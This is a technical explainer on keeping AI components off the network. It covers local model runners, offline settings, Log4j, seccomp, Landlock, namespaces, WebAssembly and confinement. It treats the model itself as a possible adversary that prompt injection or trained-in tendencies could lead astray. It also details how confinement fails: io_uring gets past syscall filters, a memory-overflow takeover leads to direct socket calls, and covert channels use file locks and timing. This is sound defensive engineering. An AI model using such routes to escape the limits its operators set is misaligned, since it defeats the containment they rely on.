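# AI components without network access: what removing the capability guarantees and what risks remain

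## What does it mean for an AI component to have no network access?

An AI component is a part of a larger system that runs a trained model and has its own boundary. Examples include the process on a phone that turns speech into text and the program on a laptop that answers questions about a document. The component has no network access if it cannot open a connection or send data to another machine. Engineers build components this way to keep private data on a device, protect a valuable model from theft, or stop a model from acting on other computers. Some do it for reasons that have little to do with security, such as speed, cost or use on an aeroplane. The word "offline" covers all of these cases, which causes a lot of confusion.

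Engineers can keep a component off the network by leaving it a means of connecting but forbidding the use of it, or by building it without one. Following what an AI program does with a prompt makes the difference easier to see, because most of that work involves no other machine.

### One prompt through a local program

A model is stored on disk as a file of numbers, called weights, that are produced by training. Running the model on an input to get an output is called inference. llama.cpp is an open-source program that runs inference for language models on ordinary computers. Its *README.md* gives two ways to start it. The user can point to a model file already on the disk, or name a model on Hugging Face, a company that hosts a large public collection of models, and the program will download the file first. Here we assume the file is already on the disk.

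When a user types a question into an application, such as a chat window or text editor, the application passes the text to the inference process, which is often a separate program running in the background. According to the *llama-server* manual page from Debian, a version of Linux, the llama.cpp server listens at the address 127.0.0.1, port 8080, by default. A computer uses that address to reach itself, so the text passes between the two programs without leaving the computer.

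By then the inference process has loaded the weights from the disk. It splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns them into numbers, and combines those with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions. This produces a score for every token that could come next. The process picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. It then sends the finished answer back to the application, which displays it.

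This whole sequence can run on one machine. The model's weights and the text it produces cannot open a network connection. Only the program around the model can, either for reasons unrelated to the model's output or because a programmer wrote it to act on that output.

### Where a connection can arise

Programs of this kind do connect, though, for several reasons. One is to download the model, but the traffic may continue afterward. Hugging Face's *Environment variables* page, which documents the settings of the company's software library, warns that the download function still sends a request to check for a newer version even when the latest file is already on the disk. A user who believes the program is only loading a local file is contacting Hugging Face each time, unless they set the variable HF_HUB_OFFLINE.

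A second source is telemetry, the usage reports that a program sends to its developer. Hugging Face's libraries collect some data by default, and a separate variable turns this off. The *Privacy Policy* of Ollama, another program for downloading and running models, states that Ollama may collect limited metadata, such as the app version and the number of requests, but no prompts or answers.

Software that runs a model locally may still use the network to update itself. According to LM Studio's *Offline Operation* page, users can chat with a downloaded model in the desktop application without an internet connection, but the built-in updater makes a network request when they open the application. Ollama downloads its updates automatically on macOS and Windows, according to its *FAQ*.

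Plug-ins are harder to reason about because somebody else wrote them. LM Studio lets users install MCP (Model Context Protocol) servers, a standard way of giving a model extra tools, and use them with local models. An MCP server is a separate program and can connect wherever its author chose. The server version of llama.cpp has an experimental setting for using MCP servers, along with some built-in tools, one of which executes shell commands, the typed instructions that start other programs. Debian documents these tools as off by default and advises against enabling them in untrusted environments, because a model that can run shell commands can start nearly any program on the machine, including one that uploads files.

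Finally, a local model can be used alongside tools that run on remote servers. Raycast, a desktop application for launching programs and commands, can send a conversation to an Ollama model on the same computer. Raycast promises on its *Local Models* page that these conversations stay on that computer, but a few tools, such as image generation, run on Raycast's servers and need the internet. Ollama also offers cloud-hosted models and web search in the same program that runs local models, with a setting that disables both.

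All of this comes from the vendors' own descriptions of their software. Those descriptions are good evidence that these connections exist, since a vendor has little reason to invent them, but weaker evidence that there are no others.

### From the program to the network card

A program normally makes network connections the same way, whatever their purpose. On Linux, it first calls a library function, which is ready-made code. Hugging Face's library, for example, uses the Python function requests.get by default. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls the network hardware, so the program must then make a system call, which is a request for the kernel to perform an operation.

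According to Ubuntu's *syscalls* manual page, programs generally make system calls through wrapper functions in the standard C library. A program can also make a system call directly, so removing the wrapper function doesn't prevent the call, and monitoring only the wrapper misses direct calls.

To open a network connection, a program first makes the system call `socket`, which creates an endpoint for communication and returns a file descriptor, a small number the program uses to refer to that endpoint. The program must specify the kind of endpoint it wants. Linux man-pages' *socket(2)* page lists more than twenty kinds, including the two versions of the Internet Protocol, Bluetooth, the bus that links the controllers inside a car, and a local kind for programs on the same machine. If a rule blocks only the two internet kinds, the program could still use Bluetooth on a machine that has a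 Bluetooth radio.

To send a stream of data, the program next calls connect with the other machine's address, then writes to the descriptor. To send a datagram, which is a single self-contained message, it can skip connect and name the recipient in the sending call. So blocking connect alone would also fail to stop data from leaving.

The Linux manual page *socket(7)* describes the socket interface as lying between the user's process and the network protocol stacks in the kernel. These stacks are code that splits data into packets and addresses them. A driver then passes the packets to the network card, which converts them into electrical, optical or radio signals.

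The socket call can also fail, and two of its documented errors happen to illustrate the distinction with which this section began. One error means that the program lacks permission to create a socket of that type. The other means that the system does not support that kind of address at all. In the first case the capability is there and a rule forbids its use; in the second there is nothing to forbid. (The error code is a hint and not proof, since the author of a filter can choose which error the program receives.)

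A policy restriction is a rule, setting or filter that forbids the use of a network capability that still exists. Structural absence is a design in which the capability does not exist at a named layer, whether the code, the operating system or the hardware. The layer needs to be named because a capability that is absent at one layer can still be present at another. For example, a program compiled without network code may run on a kernel that opens connections for other programs. HF_HUB_OFFLINE and Ollama's switch for cloud features are policy restrictions. So is the "offline" option in the server version of llama.cpp, which makes it use only files it has already downloaded. All three programs still contain the code for connecting to the network, and changing one setting re-enables it.

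An air gap is the absence of any wired or wireless connection between a machine or network and outside networks. An unplugged machine with a working Wi-Fi card is therefore not air-gapped. An air gap can also surround a whole network, within which machines may exchange data freely. Some vendors use the term more loosely. IBM's *What is an air gap?* page distinguishes physical, logical and cloud air gaps and rates the last two as less secure, though more practical to keep up to date. Only the physical kind fits the definition above, so a buyer should check which kind a seller means by "air-gapped".

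### Three things people call "offline"

In product descriptions, "offline" most often means that the model runs on the device and needs no server. A program can be offline in this sense and still connect to a network when one is available, so the label doesn't guarantee security. LM Studio, for example, doesn't need a connection to chat with a model, but it makes one on opening if it can. A popular home test is to switch off the Wi-Fi and check that the model still answers. This shows only that the model works without a connection, not what the program will send when the Wi-Fi comes back or whether it kept a record to send later.

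In a stronger sense, "no network access" means that a process cannot open a connection. This is a real security property, but it covers only that one program. The computer may still be online, and another program on it may act as a broker, a separate service that fetches or sends data on behalf of the offline component. On Linux, a process can also inherit a descriptor for a connection that another program opened earlier. Unless something closes that descriptor, the process can write to it without ever calling `socket`. A more careful claim would be that the process can neither open a connection nor hold one.

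The third meaning is that the machine has no network connection at all, which is an air gap around a single computer. Programs on it can still call `socket` successfully, and a chat window can still exchange data with its inference process through 127.0.0.1, but the data cannot leave the machine over a network.

The three are not interchangeable. A model that needs no server may run in a process with full network access, as most local programs do by default. A process that cannot connect to the network may belong to an application that depends on a remote model and reaches it through a broker. When a vendor describes a feature as offline, it is useful to ask whether the vendor means the model, the process or the machine.

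### What is at stake, and who might threaten it

Whether removing network access is worth the trouble depends on what the owner wants to protect. For most people, that is first of all user data, which includes prompts, documents and answers, but also passwords and access tokens, which the user may not think of as data. Hugging Face notes that its library stores the user's token in a folder on the same disk and, when the user is logged in, sends it by default with every request to the company's servers.

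The weights are a second asset, and their value varies widely. If a company has spent heavily on training a model and has not released it, a leaked copy is a serious loss. Someone running a free public model loses nothing if the file is stolen, but secret changes to it could do great harm. The third asset is other people's computers, accounts and services, which a connected component could damage or misuse.

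Several kinds of adversary could threaten these. A remote attacker works from another machine and needs a way in, which the owner sometimes provides by changing the listening address from 127.0.0.1 to one the whole network can reach. Even at the default address, an attacker may have a way in through the user's browser. Debian documents that the llama.cpp server by default accepts requests from web pages of any origin and requires no key, so a hostile page may be able to send it prompts, depending on what the browser allows. A malicious supplier tampers with the program, a plug-in or the weights before the user receives them. An insider abuses legitimate access, for example by copying files onto a USB stick, which network restrictions cannot prevent.

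The last adversary is the model itself. It may produce output that causes harm when the surrounding program acts on it, such as a command that deletes files or sends a document to a stranger. The model may do this by mistake, because someone hid instructions in a text it reads, or because of tendencies it acquired in training. The cause matters less to the component's design than one might expect, because a command to send something fails regardless of its cause if the program has no means of sending.

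Security engineers sort possible harms by three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data. Integrity means that nobody can alter data or programs without authorisation, and availability means that the system works when its users need it. A lack of network access affects these three properties very differently.

Removing network access protects confidentiality the most, because a stolen document has to be sent somewhere. It also protects integrity somewhat, because a remote attacker loses the direct route to changing files, but tampered weights will give the same tampered answers with or without a connection. It can help or hurt availability. A local model keeps working when a distant server fails or the vendor shuts the service down, but it depends entirely on one machine and no longer receives updates automatically. LM Studio, for example, cannot update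 through its own updater without the internet. An old version may contain known flaws that threaten integrity. The owner has to bring in the new version by hand, and attackers have used files brought in that way to reach machines behind an air gap.

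## How does forbidding network access differ from removing it?

A component that is forbidden to connect to a network and one that has no means of connecting behave identically as long as nothing goes wrong. They differ in what would have to go wrong, or what an attacker would have to do, for the component to connect. The arrangement is a policy restriction if someone only has to change a setting or find a case that the rule doesn't cover. If someone first has to supply a missing part, such as code, a network interface or a card, it is structural absence at the layer where the part is missing.

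Here are the answers for ten common arrangements, running roughly from the application down to the hardware.

| Arrangement | Kind and layer | What would let the component connect |
|---|---|---|
| Offline setting in the application | Policy, code | Somebody changes or mistypes it, or some code never reads it |
| Firewall rule | Policy, operating system | An administrator drops the rule, or traffic takes a form it doesn't match |
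| System-call filter (seccomp) | Policy, operating system | The filter leaves a suitable call open, or the kernel has a flaw |
| Landlock rules | Policy, operating system | The kernel is too old, the protocol has no rule, or the kernel has a flaw |
| Empty network namespace | Structural, operating system | A privileged program adds an interface, or the kernel has a flaw |
| Permission never granted | Policy, operating system | A user or an update grants it |
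| Program built without network code | Structural, code | An attacker runs new code in the process, or a library brings the code back |
| WebAssembly module given no network functions | Structural, code | The host program supplies one, or the runtime has a flaw |
| Kernel without a network stack | Structural, operating system | Somebody starts another kernel, or an attacker in the kernel brings a stack |
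| Machine without a network card | Structural, hardware | Somebody plugs one in |

Anyone in the room can plug in a USB network adapter in a few seconds, while an expert may need months to find a usable flaw in a kernel, so the middle column doesn't rank the arrangements by strength.

### Settings in AI programs

A small mistake can defeat a setting that forbids network access. For example, the variable HF_HUB_OFFLINE stops Hugging Face's library from contacting the company's servers. Hugging Face documents 1, ON, YES and TRUE, in upper or lower case, as the values that turn such a variable on. The library treats anything else as off, so a program run with HF_HUB_OFFLINE=enabled can still connect. The variable also blocks only requests to the Hub, the company's collection of models, so other code in the same process can still connect to other servers.

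The name of the setting has changed too, and is now HF_HUB_OFFLINE. Hugging Face's datasets library used to have its own variable, HF_DATASETS_OFFLINE, which the library still reads but the documentation no longer lists. The instructions for the transformers library, which loads and runs models, also switched from TRANSFORMERS_OFFLINE to HF_HUB_OFFLINE. Older guides may still give the old names.

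A programmer can instead pass an option called local_files_only when loading a model, but this only works if every library in between passes it on. debanjum, a developer of the AI assistant Khoj, found that one such library had no way to do this, and decided to have Khoj set HF_HUB_OFFLINE itself when there was no internet. *Using TableTransformer in Standalone Mode Without Hugging Face Hub Access*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, describes a program that loaded a downloaded model for finding tables in documents from a local folder, but still tried to fetch a second model that the first relies on. The user noticed because the connection failed. The download would probably have succeeded unnoticed on a connected machine.

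Some offline settings work only if everyone who writes code for the program cooperates. *Source code for oats.core.offline*, from the AI coding tool open-agent-tools-coder, contains a strict offline mode that a comment describes as advisory. Plug-in authors are supposed to call a checking function before they open a socket, but nothing stops a plug-in that doesn't call it.

Even a plug-in that does call the function can reach some public servers, without anyone having altered the function. The function always permits local addresses, which it recognises by their first few characters. One prefix on its list, "172.2", is meant to cover the private addresses from 172.20 to 172.29, but it also matches 172.217, a range Google uses for its public servers.

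### Log4j, December 2021

The best-known comparison between turning a feature off with a setting and deleting it comes from outside AI. Log4j, maintained by the Apache Software Foundation, is a library that Java programs use to write log files. When a log message contained an expression in a certain format, a feature called lookups replaced the expression with a value from somewhere else. One kind of lookup used JNDI, a Java interface for finding things in directories, including directories on other machines. Hardly anyone needs a logging library that opens outgoing connections, and many users didn't know theirs could.

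To exploit the Log4j flaw CVE-2021-44228, an attacker only had to get the right expression into a log, for example by sending it to a website as the browser's name. Log4j then sent a request to the attacker's server, fetched a malicious payload and executed it, according to SecurityWeek.

On 10 December, *CVE-2021-44228* (Bechler, 2021) presented two workarounds as equal alternatives for users who couldn't upgrade straight away. They could set the option formatMsgNoLookups to true or delete the class JndiLookup from the library. A class is a unit of Java code, and a Java library is a zip archive, so a single command can delete the class.

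Apache's bug report *JNDI lookups in layout (not message patterns) enabled in Log4j2 < 2.16.0* explains why the option soon proved insufficient. The option stopped Log4j from resolving lookups in the message itself, but an administrator can also put lookups in the layout, the template for each line of the log, for example to print the user's login name. Log4j fetched the login name and then resolved any lookup it found inside, so someone with a JNDI expression as a login name could still make the library open a network connection.

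This was catalogued as a second vulnerability, CVE-2021-45046. Arch Linux's *CVE-2021-45046 log* warns that the earlier settings do not mitigate it, but deleting the class does. SANS Internet Storm Center passed on the same advice, quoting the official advisory's mention of code paths that the option didn't cover. The second flaw needed an unusual configuration, but Ubuntu's *CVE 2021 45046* rates its impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability as high.

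The option closed one route, and its developers would have had to know about every route to close them all. Deleting the class worked without that knowledge because both routes led to it. Similarly, programs that used Log4j's interface library without its core were never exposed to the flaws that Apache describes, because they didn't contain the lookup code.

This one case can't show that deleting a capability is always better than disabling it. The option was a formatting preference that people used as a security barrier, so the case compares a weak rule with a good removal. It was also lucky that the JNDI lookup was in one class with a known name. Log4j had other code that could use JNDI, and at the end of the month Apache fixed a flaw, CVE-2021-44832, in the part that writes logs to a database. An attacker needed permission to edit the logging configuration to exploit it, but deleting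 JndiLookup would not have prevented the attack.

Not everyone agreed at the time that the deletion was enough. In another Apache bug report, *Log4j 2.x mitigations for CVE-45046 is insufficient*, a user objected that Log4j still performed lookups when it loaded its configuration, and that the advice should include removing the risky lookups from the configuration too. The deletion command also edits only files in one folder whose names begin with "log4j-core", so it misses copies of the library inside other archives, and reinstalling the old version brings the class back.

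Apache's own repair combined both approaches. Version 2.15.0 introduced a rule restricting JNDI lookups to the local machine by default, but that proved incomplete. Version 2.16.0 removed lookups in messages altogether and used a setting to switch JNDI off by default. We hear mostly about options that failed, because nobody writes a bulletin about one that worked.

### Leaving network code out of llama.cpp

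People who compile llama.cpp themselves can try for a removal of this kind, though the options have changed recently and one has a misleading effect. An earlier version of *download.cpp*, the file that fetches models, could use two networking libraries, and the compiler included each one only if its switch was on. In January 2026, *refactor : remove libcurl, use OpenSSL when available* (angt, 2026) removed the first library. Gallouët's *build : remove LLAMA_HTTPLIB option* later removed the switch for the second. That switch had existed only because the library once failed to compile for visionOS, the system on Apple's headset. Removing it simplified the code and had nothing to do with security, but anyone who had used the switch to get an offline build lost it.

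A similar-looking option, LLAMA_OPENSSL, remains. It is on by default, and turning it off removes support for encrypted connections. According to llama.cpp's *build.md*, the program still builds and runs without it. Such a build can still use plain HTTP, which anyone along the route can read, so turning the option off is worse for confidentiality than leaving it on. Users may see an error message that HTTPS is not supported and could easily take it to mean that the program is offline.

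Building only the inference library is the option closest to real removal. llama.cpp's *build options* gives a recipe that switches off the tests, command-line tools, examples and server. However, the recipe leaves on LLAMA_BUILD_COMMON, which builds the shared utilities, including the download code, so a careful builder would turn that off too.

GGML_RPC should also stay off, because it adds code that spreads the calculation over several machines. GGML_BACKEND_DL makes the program load parts of itself from a folder when it starts, so a file that someone adds to the folder later could bring network code back.

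This leaves a library without a program, so a developer has to write one. Whether that program lacks network access then depends on what the developer puts in it. For most users, the practical choice is still a policy restriction, the run-time flag `--offline`. Gallouët's *common : allow --offline in llama download* extended the flag to the download command so that a script can check for a stored model without using the network.

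Deleting data can also count as removal. SciTools' *Local AI with no cloud calls*, a guide to a tool for analysing source code, describes a preference that turns the AI features off, then recommends deleting the model file as a "hard guarantee". But the guide also says that the tool downloads a missing model when the user selects it, so on a connected machine, selecting the model may undo the deletion.

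### Rules in the operating system

The rules described so far operate inside the program, so any code running in the same process can bypass them. It is better to enforce a rule in the kernel because a program has to go through the kernel to reach the network.

A firewall is the most familiar way to forbid network access. It compares each packet with a list of rules. On Linux, an administrator can run the component under a particular user account and add a rule that drops everything the account sends. The component can then connect if somebody deletes the rule, the machine restarts without loading it, or the component starts under a different account. It may also connect through traffic the rule doesn't match. For example, the older Linux tool iptables handles only version 4 of the Internet Protocol, and version 6 has a separate tool with its own list, so an administrator who fills in only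 one list leaves the other version's traffic unfiltered.

Seccomp works one step earlier, at the system call. A process gives the kernel a small filter program, which the kernel then runs on every system call the process makes. The filter checks the call's number and arguments, and can allow the call, make it fail or end the process. The process can't remove the filter, and every process it starts inherits it.

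A filter can refuse all `socket` calls, or only those for certain kinds of socket, because the kind is passed as a plain number. It can't limit the component to one approved server, though, because `connect` passes the destination as a pointer to the program's memory, and the filter can't follow pointers.

Seccomp's main weakness is that its list of system calls can become outdated. In 2019, Linux added an interface called io_uring, which lets a program write a batch of requests into memory it shares with the kernel. The kernel carries them out without a separate system call for each one. Those requests can include connecting to another machine and, on newer kernels, creating the socket, so a filter that blocks `socket` and `connect` but allows io_uring misses both. Docker, a widely used program for running software in isolated containers, allowed io_uring by default until late 2023.

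An older gap of the same type comes from 32-bit system calls, which many 64-bit Intel and AMD machines also accept. These calls have different numbers, so a filter that doesn't check which set a program is using may match the wrong ones. An allow-list, which permits only named calls, handles new interfaces much better than a deny-list does.

Landlock is a newer Linux feature with which a program can restrict itself without special privileges. It checks inside the kernel at the moment of connecting, so a request by way of io_uring meets the same check. Its coverage has grown version by version, and Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock* page lists the steps:

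| Landlock version | What a program can newly restrict |
|---|---|
| 4 | TCP, the protocol for streams of data, by port number |
| 6 | Local sockets that have an abstract name |
| 9 | Local sockets that appear as files |
| 10 | UDP, the protocol for single messages, by port number |
| 12 | Use of namespaces and of administrator privileges |

Until version 10, a program that had forbidden itself every TCP connection could still send data by UDP. The network rules cover port numbers but not addresses, so a program allowed to connect to port 443 can do so on any machine. The current list of rights does not cover Bluetooth or the other kinds of socket.

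Forbidding TCP doesn't necessarily block its close relatives. One is Multipath TCP, which can spread a connection over several routes, such as Wi-Fi and a mobile network, and falls back to ordinary TCP if the other side doesn't support it. Landlock's TCP rights used to block it by accident. The developers treated this as a bug because it broke programs that relied on the protocol, and according to the Linux kernel documentation, TCP rights now apply only to TCP sockets. So on a kernel that has this fix and supports Multipath TCP, a program that forbids itself all TCP and UDP can still open a Multipath TCP connection to an ordinary web server. The update weakened the restriction without any change to the program's own rule.

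The same program can also have different protection on different machines. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) recommends a best-effort approach, in which the program checks the kernel's Landlock version and leaves out whatever that kernel doesn't support. The guide's example drops the network rules on a kernel with Landlock version 3 and prints a message on a kernel without Landlock, and in both cases it keeps running. This is sensible for a developer who wants software to run everywhere and be as safe as each machine allows. But it makes any promise that a component is offline depend on the kernel, so an owner who has made that promise needs the program to refuse to start on a kernel that can't enforce the network rules. Where the rules do apply, Salaün notes that a thread can add restrictions later but can never remove them.

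Leaving a permission ungranted also forbids network access without removing it. If an Android app doesn't declare the internet permission, the operating system blocks it from using the phone's network stack and radio. A new version of the app that declares the permission could use both.

### Absence in the operating system and the hardware

A network namespace is a separate set of interfaces, addresses and routes that the kernel keeps for a group of processes. A new namespace has only a loopback interface, which a computer uses to reach itself, and it starts switched off. A process inside can still call `socket` and get a descriptor, but if it tries to reach another machine, it gets the error "Network is unreachable".

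This counts as removal under the test because there is no prohibition to lift. To restore access, somebody has to create an interface and link it to the outside. One could argue that this is still a rule, since the kernel has everything it needs to connect. The absence of a route is real, but only at that layer and only for that process.

A process that tries to leave its empty namespace for the machine's main one will normally fail. According to the Linux kernel documentation, joining a namespace requires administrator privileges over that namespace, and a process can have every privilege inside its own without having any over the main one. However, the ability to create namespaces adds a risk, because the privileges a process has inside a namespace it creates let it reach parts of the kernel that ordinary programs can't, and any of those parts may contain a flaw. Version 12 of Landlock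 lets a program give up the ability to create namespaces.

Moving a process into an empty network namespace doesn't cut off all communication. A socket that the process opened or inherited before the move still belongs to the old namespace and still works. Local sockets that appear as files stay reachable through the file system, so the component may be able to communicate with a program on the same machine that has network access.

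A builder can go further and compile Linux without its network stack. The `socket` call then fails for every program on the machine, regardless of user or privileges. Many ordinary programs will not start because they use local sockets to talk to each other. A builder can instead leave out only the internet protocols and keep local sockets. To connect such a machine to a network, someone has to boot it with a different kernel, or an attacker who already controls the kernel has to supply a network stack and a driver for the network card.

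Finally, the machine may have no network card. This is the only arrangement in the list in which no software can open a network connection, whatever flaws it has. It can still fail physically if somebody plugs in an adapter or a phone, or if the owner overlooks networking hardware that was there from the beginning. Laptops often have Wi-Fi and Bluetooth on the same module, and many servers contain a separate management processor that has its own network port and runs even when the main computer is off.

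### Ambient authority

Salaün describes the goal of Landlock as restricting "ambient rights", such as global network access. The concept of ambient rights explains why the work of forbidding access is so often never finished.

In *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966), Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described a computer on which every running computation has a list of capabilities. Each capability points to one object, such as a piece of memory or a device, and specifies what the computation may do with it. If an object isn't on the list, the computation has no way to act on it. In most operating systems, a program instead names what it wants, such as a file or an address, and the system checks whether the user running the program is allowed to access it.

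*Capability Myths Demolished* (Mark Miller, Ka-Ping Yee and Jonathan Shapiro, 2003) calls the second arrangement ambient authority, in which a program exercises its authority automatically, without selecting which authority it is using. Network access on an ordinary Linux machine is an extreme case, because by default any process may try to connect to any address in the world without a check.

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the classic example of what goes wrong. A company had given its compiler, a program that translates source code, permission to write to a system folder so that it could record statistics there. Users could also tell the compiler where to save debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the bills. The compiler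 had both its own authority and the user's, and could not state which one it was using for which file. If the compiler had required the user to hand over a capability for the output file, the trick would have failed, because the user had none for the billing file.

Like that compiler, an AI program that fetches any address its model writes connects with its own authority, even if the model copied the address from a hostile document. A rule against this has to separate good addresses from bad ones, and the list of them is never complete.

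The object-capability model applies Dennis and Van Horn's idea to the objects inside a program. In his dissertation *Robust Composition* (2006), Miller lists the only ways one object can get a reference to another. The first object may have had the reference from the start, created the other object, received the reference from its own creator, or received it from a third object that holds references to both. An object without a reference to the network can't reach it, even if other objects in the same program can. A reviewer can therefore check whether a component has network access by tracing references, without having to anticipate every bad thing it might try.

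WebAssembly, a widely used compact code format that browsers and other host programs can run, works much like this. It has no instructions for input or output, so a module can do either only through functions the host gives it. If a host runs a model in a module and passes in no function that leads to the network, the module can only calculate and return an answer. A carelessly written host may still pass in a function that allows more than intended, such as one that opens a file from any location, including a web address. An attacker may also find a flaw in the runtime and escape from the module into the host, which is usually an ordinary process with ambient authority over the whole network.

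A Linux file descriptor is close to a capability, because any process that holds one can use it. A sandbox can therefore block the system calls that create connections and give the component exactly the descriptors it needs.

### When a rule is stronger than a removal

Removal is not the right choice in every circumstance. Suppose developers delete every line that uses the network from a Python program. The program's own code no longer has network access, but Python comes with a socket module, and an attacker who gets the program to run a few lines of new code can import that module and connect.

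The strictest mode of seccomp lets a program only read and write through descriptors that are already open, return from an interruption, and exit. A program that starts in this mode with no open connection cannot make one, even if it still contains all its network code or an attacker adds more. This is a policy restriction, but defeating it is far harder than getting around the removal of network code from a Python program, because the attacker would need a flaw in the kernel.

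So where a restriction is applied can matter more than whether it forbids network access or removes it. A rule enforced by the kernel applies to all the code in a process, while removing network access from the program affects only the code that its developers shipped.

The argument holds only for a rule that is complete and in force, and most of the rules in the examples above were not: a value was misspelled, a kernel lacked the feature, or an interface was newer than the list. A missing rule usually leaves the component connected and working normally, so nobody notices. When access is removed, the opposite mistake, leaving out something the component needs, tends to produce an error message. An allow-list in the kernel shares some of that advantage, because anything left off it fails, but it does nothing if someone starts the program without it.

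Removing the network code matters more when the owner mainly fears updates, plug-ins and tired administrators, because an oversight won't put it back. An owner who expects hostile code inside the process needs the kernel or the hardware to block access, because that code brings its own means of connecting. The owner can also combine the measures by running a library without network code in a process with an empty namespace and a short allow-list. This takes little more effort than either measure alone, and if one measure fails, the others still apply.

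## What does removal guarantee, and how can it be checked?

A program's state is everything that determines what it does next, including the contents of its memory, its settings and the version of the kernel it runs on. A state is reachable if some sequence of events can lead to it. Those events include updates, an administrator's typing mistakes and inputs that an attacker chooses.

A policy restriction keeps a component off the network only if, in every reachable state, its check refuses every request that would send data to another machine. The misspelled value `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=enabled` leads to a state where the check allows such requests, and so does a kernel too old for Landlock's network rules.

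Structural absence means that a named layer offers the component no operation that sends data to another machine. The component can act only through the operations it has, so the guarantee holds in every state, provided that the layers beneath are intact. This is also easier to check than a guarantee that depends on the component's state, because it requires only a list of the layer's operations, which may fit on a page, and not a list of every state the program can reach, which nobody can produce for an ordinary program.

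### What has to be intact

| Layer | What has to be true | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | It gives the component only the operations that its design describes | A flaw lets the component run code with the kernel's privileges |
| Hypervisor (the program that divides a computer into virtual machines) | It attaches no network interface and keeps the virtual machines apart | An administrator attaches an interface from outside, or a program escapes through a flaw |
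| Firmware (the software stored in the hardware) | It starts the intended kernel and makes no connections itself | An attacker replaces it, or a management processor has its own network service |
| Hardware | The processor enforces the boundaries between programs, and no forgotten device can transmit | The processor has a fault, or the inventory missed a radio |
| Build process | The program that runs matches the source code that somebody reviewed | A compromised compiler or build machine adds code |

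Which rows matter depends on whether the hardware or only the program lacks network capability. For a machine without network hardware, the guarantee depends mainly on the hardware inventory, and also on the limits of physical leakage, such as sound and radio emissions. For a program without network code, it depends on every row and on the processor running only that program's code.

### One takeover, four designs

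That last condition is the easiest to break. Suppose a developer builds an inference program in C++ without any network code. The program saves its intermediate results to a file and reloads them later so that users can resume a long conversation. The file includes a count of its entries, and the program multiplies this count by the size of an entry to work out how many bytes to copy into memory.

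An attacker who can edit the file enters a very large number. If multiplying it gives a result too large for the variable that stores it, the result wraps around to a smaller number, like a car's mileage counter rolling over. The calculated size then no longer matches the memory the program has reserved, and the program copies the attacker's bytes past the end of that memory. Those bytes may overwrite a function pointer, which is the address of code the program will run later. When the program next uses the pointer, the processor jumps to an address the attacker chose.

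llama.cpp had a flaw of this kind. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43629* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, a crafted file of saved state could lead to arbitrary code execution in builds b4882 to b9058. The attacker needed write access to the folder of saved states, so a prompt alone would not have been enough. The faulty function restores saved results and has nothing to do with networking, so leaving out the network code would not have removed it. NVD's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail* (2026) describes a related error in the code that reads model files, where an earlier fix had overlooked some areas.

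Most systems don't let a program execute bytes it stored as data, so attackers usually chain together short pieces of instructions that the program already contains. A few pieces are enough to open a network connection. On Linux with a 64-bit Intel or AMD processor, `socket` is system call number 41 and `connect` is number 42. The attacker puts the number in the right register and runs the processor's system-call instruction, which appears many times in the standard C library. The kernel then opens the connection, because it hasn't been configured to block it. Removing the networking code therefore only stops the program from using the network when it runs as written, for example to check for updates or send usage reports.

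If the same program runs under a system-call filter that blocks every way of creating a connection, the attack works as before until the attacker's code calls `socket` and the kernel rejects the call. The attacker controls the process and can read the user's prompts or falsify the answers, but needs a second flaw, this time in the kernel, to send anything over a network.

The filter makes that second flaw harder to find, because the attacker cannot probe the kernel code behind the system calls it refuses. *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, recommends filters for this purpose but warns that filtering system calls "isn't a sandbox" in itself. Some filters also hand the decision to another program, which can answer the call itself and place a new descriptor in the filtered process, possibly one for an open connection. That program must therefore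 be intact too. The documentation also warns sandbox builders not to allow `ptrace`, a system call for debugging, without extreme care, because a process can use it to escape the filter.

In the third version, the developer compiles the inference program to WebAssembly and gives the module no function that leads to the network. The multiplication can still overflow, and the attacker's bytes can still overwrite other data in the module's memory, but the attacker gains much less from this. Wasmtime's *Security*, which documents a widely used WebAssembly runtime, explains that return addresses lie outside the memory the module can access and that every jump or call goes to a known, type-checked destination. The attacker may be able to make the module call the wrong one of its own functions or pass strange arguments to a host function, but there is no system-call instruction for the attacker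 to reach.

Every function that the host provides to a module needs checking, even one that only prints text. Some terminals respond to control sequences in the text by writing files or executing commands. Wasmtime now replaces such sequences with inert ones when the output goes to a terminal.

The runtime can have flaws too. On 9 April 2026, the Bytecode Alliance, which maintains Wasmtime, published twelve security advisories, three times as many as in all of 2025 (*Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories*, 2026). Its team had found eleven of the twelve in three weeks with tools built on language models. Two of the advisories described critical flaws that could let a module reach memory outside its sandbox. Neither flaw affected Cranelift, Wasmtime's main compiler, on ordinary Intel and AMD machines. According to JuliaLang's *Wasmtime*, one affected only 64-bit ARM processors running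 modules with 64-bit memories, on hosts that had switched off a default protection. An attacker who escapes the sandbox may be able to run code in the host process. Unless the kernel also refuses connections, that is the same situation as in the first version of the example.

In the last version, the machine has no network card. An attacker who takes over the process and then the kernel still has no hardware to connect with. Malware often starts small and downloads the rest of itself, but here the file has to contain the whole attack. The attack can still delete documents, corrupt the weights or hide data on a USB stick that somebody later carries out.

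### Lampson's confinement problem

Data can leave a system without a network, on a USB stick or in many less obvious places. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can run somebody else's program on confidential data without the program leaking the data to the program's owner. He pointed out that a customer who gets wrong results has them as evidence, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

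His examples need only one computer with several users. The program could store the data until its owner next calls it, write it to a file, or send a message to another process. It could also encode data in the bill, since the owner gets a copy. A bill with 1,024 possible values can carry ten bits.

A confined program can leak data using only file locks. Suppose the system lets a program open a file for writing only if no other program has it open. The confined program opens a certain file to signal a 1 and leaves it closed to signal a 0. The owner's program then tries to open the same file for writing, and an error means 1. Two more files signal when a bit is ready and when it has been received. The confined program opens only files it is allowed to read. If each bit takes a millisecond, a ten-character password at eight bits per character takes 80 milliseconds to send.

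In the subtlest example, the program sends data by varying how much it computes and uses the disk, and another program receives the data by measuring how fast the computer runs. This signal is noisy, but Lampson notes that a suitable code can carry data reliably through any amount of noise, though perhaps very slowly.

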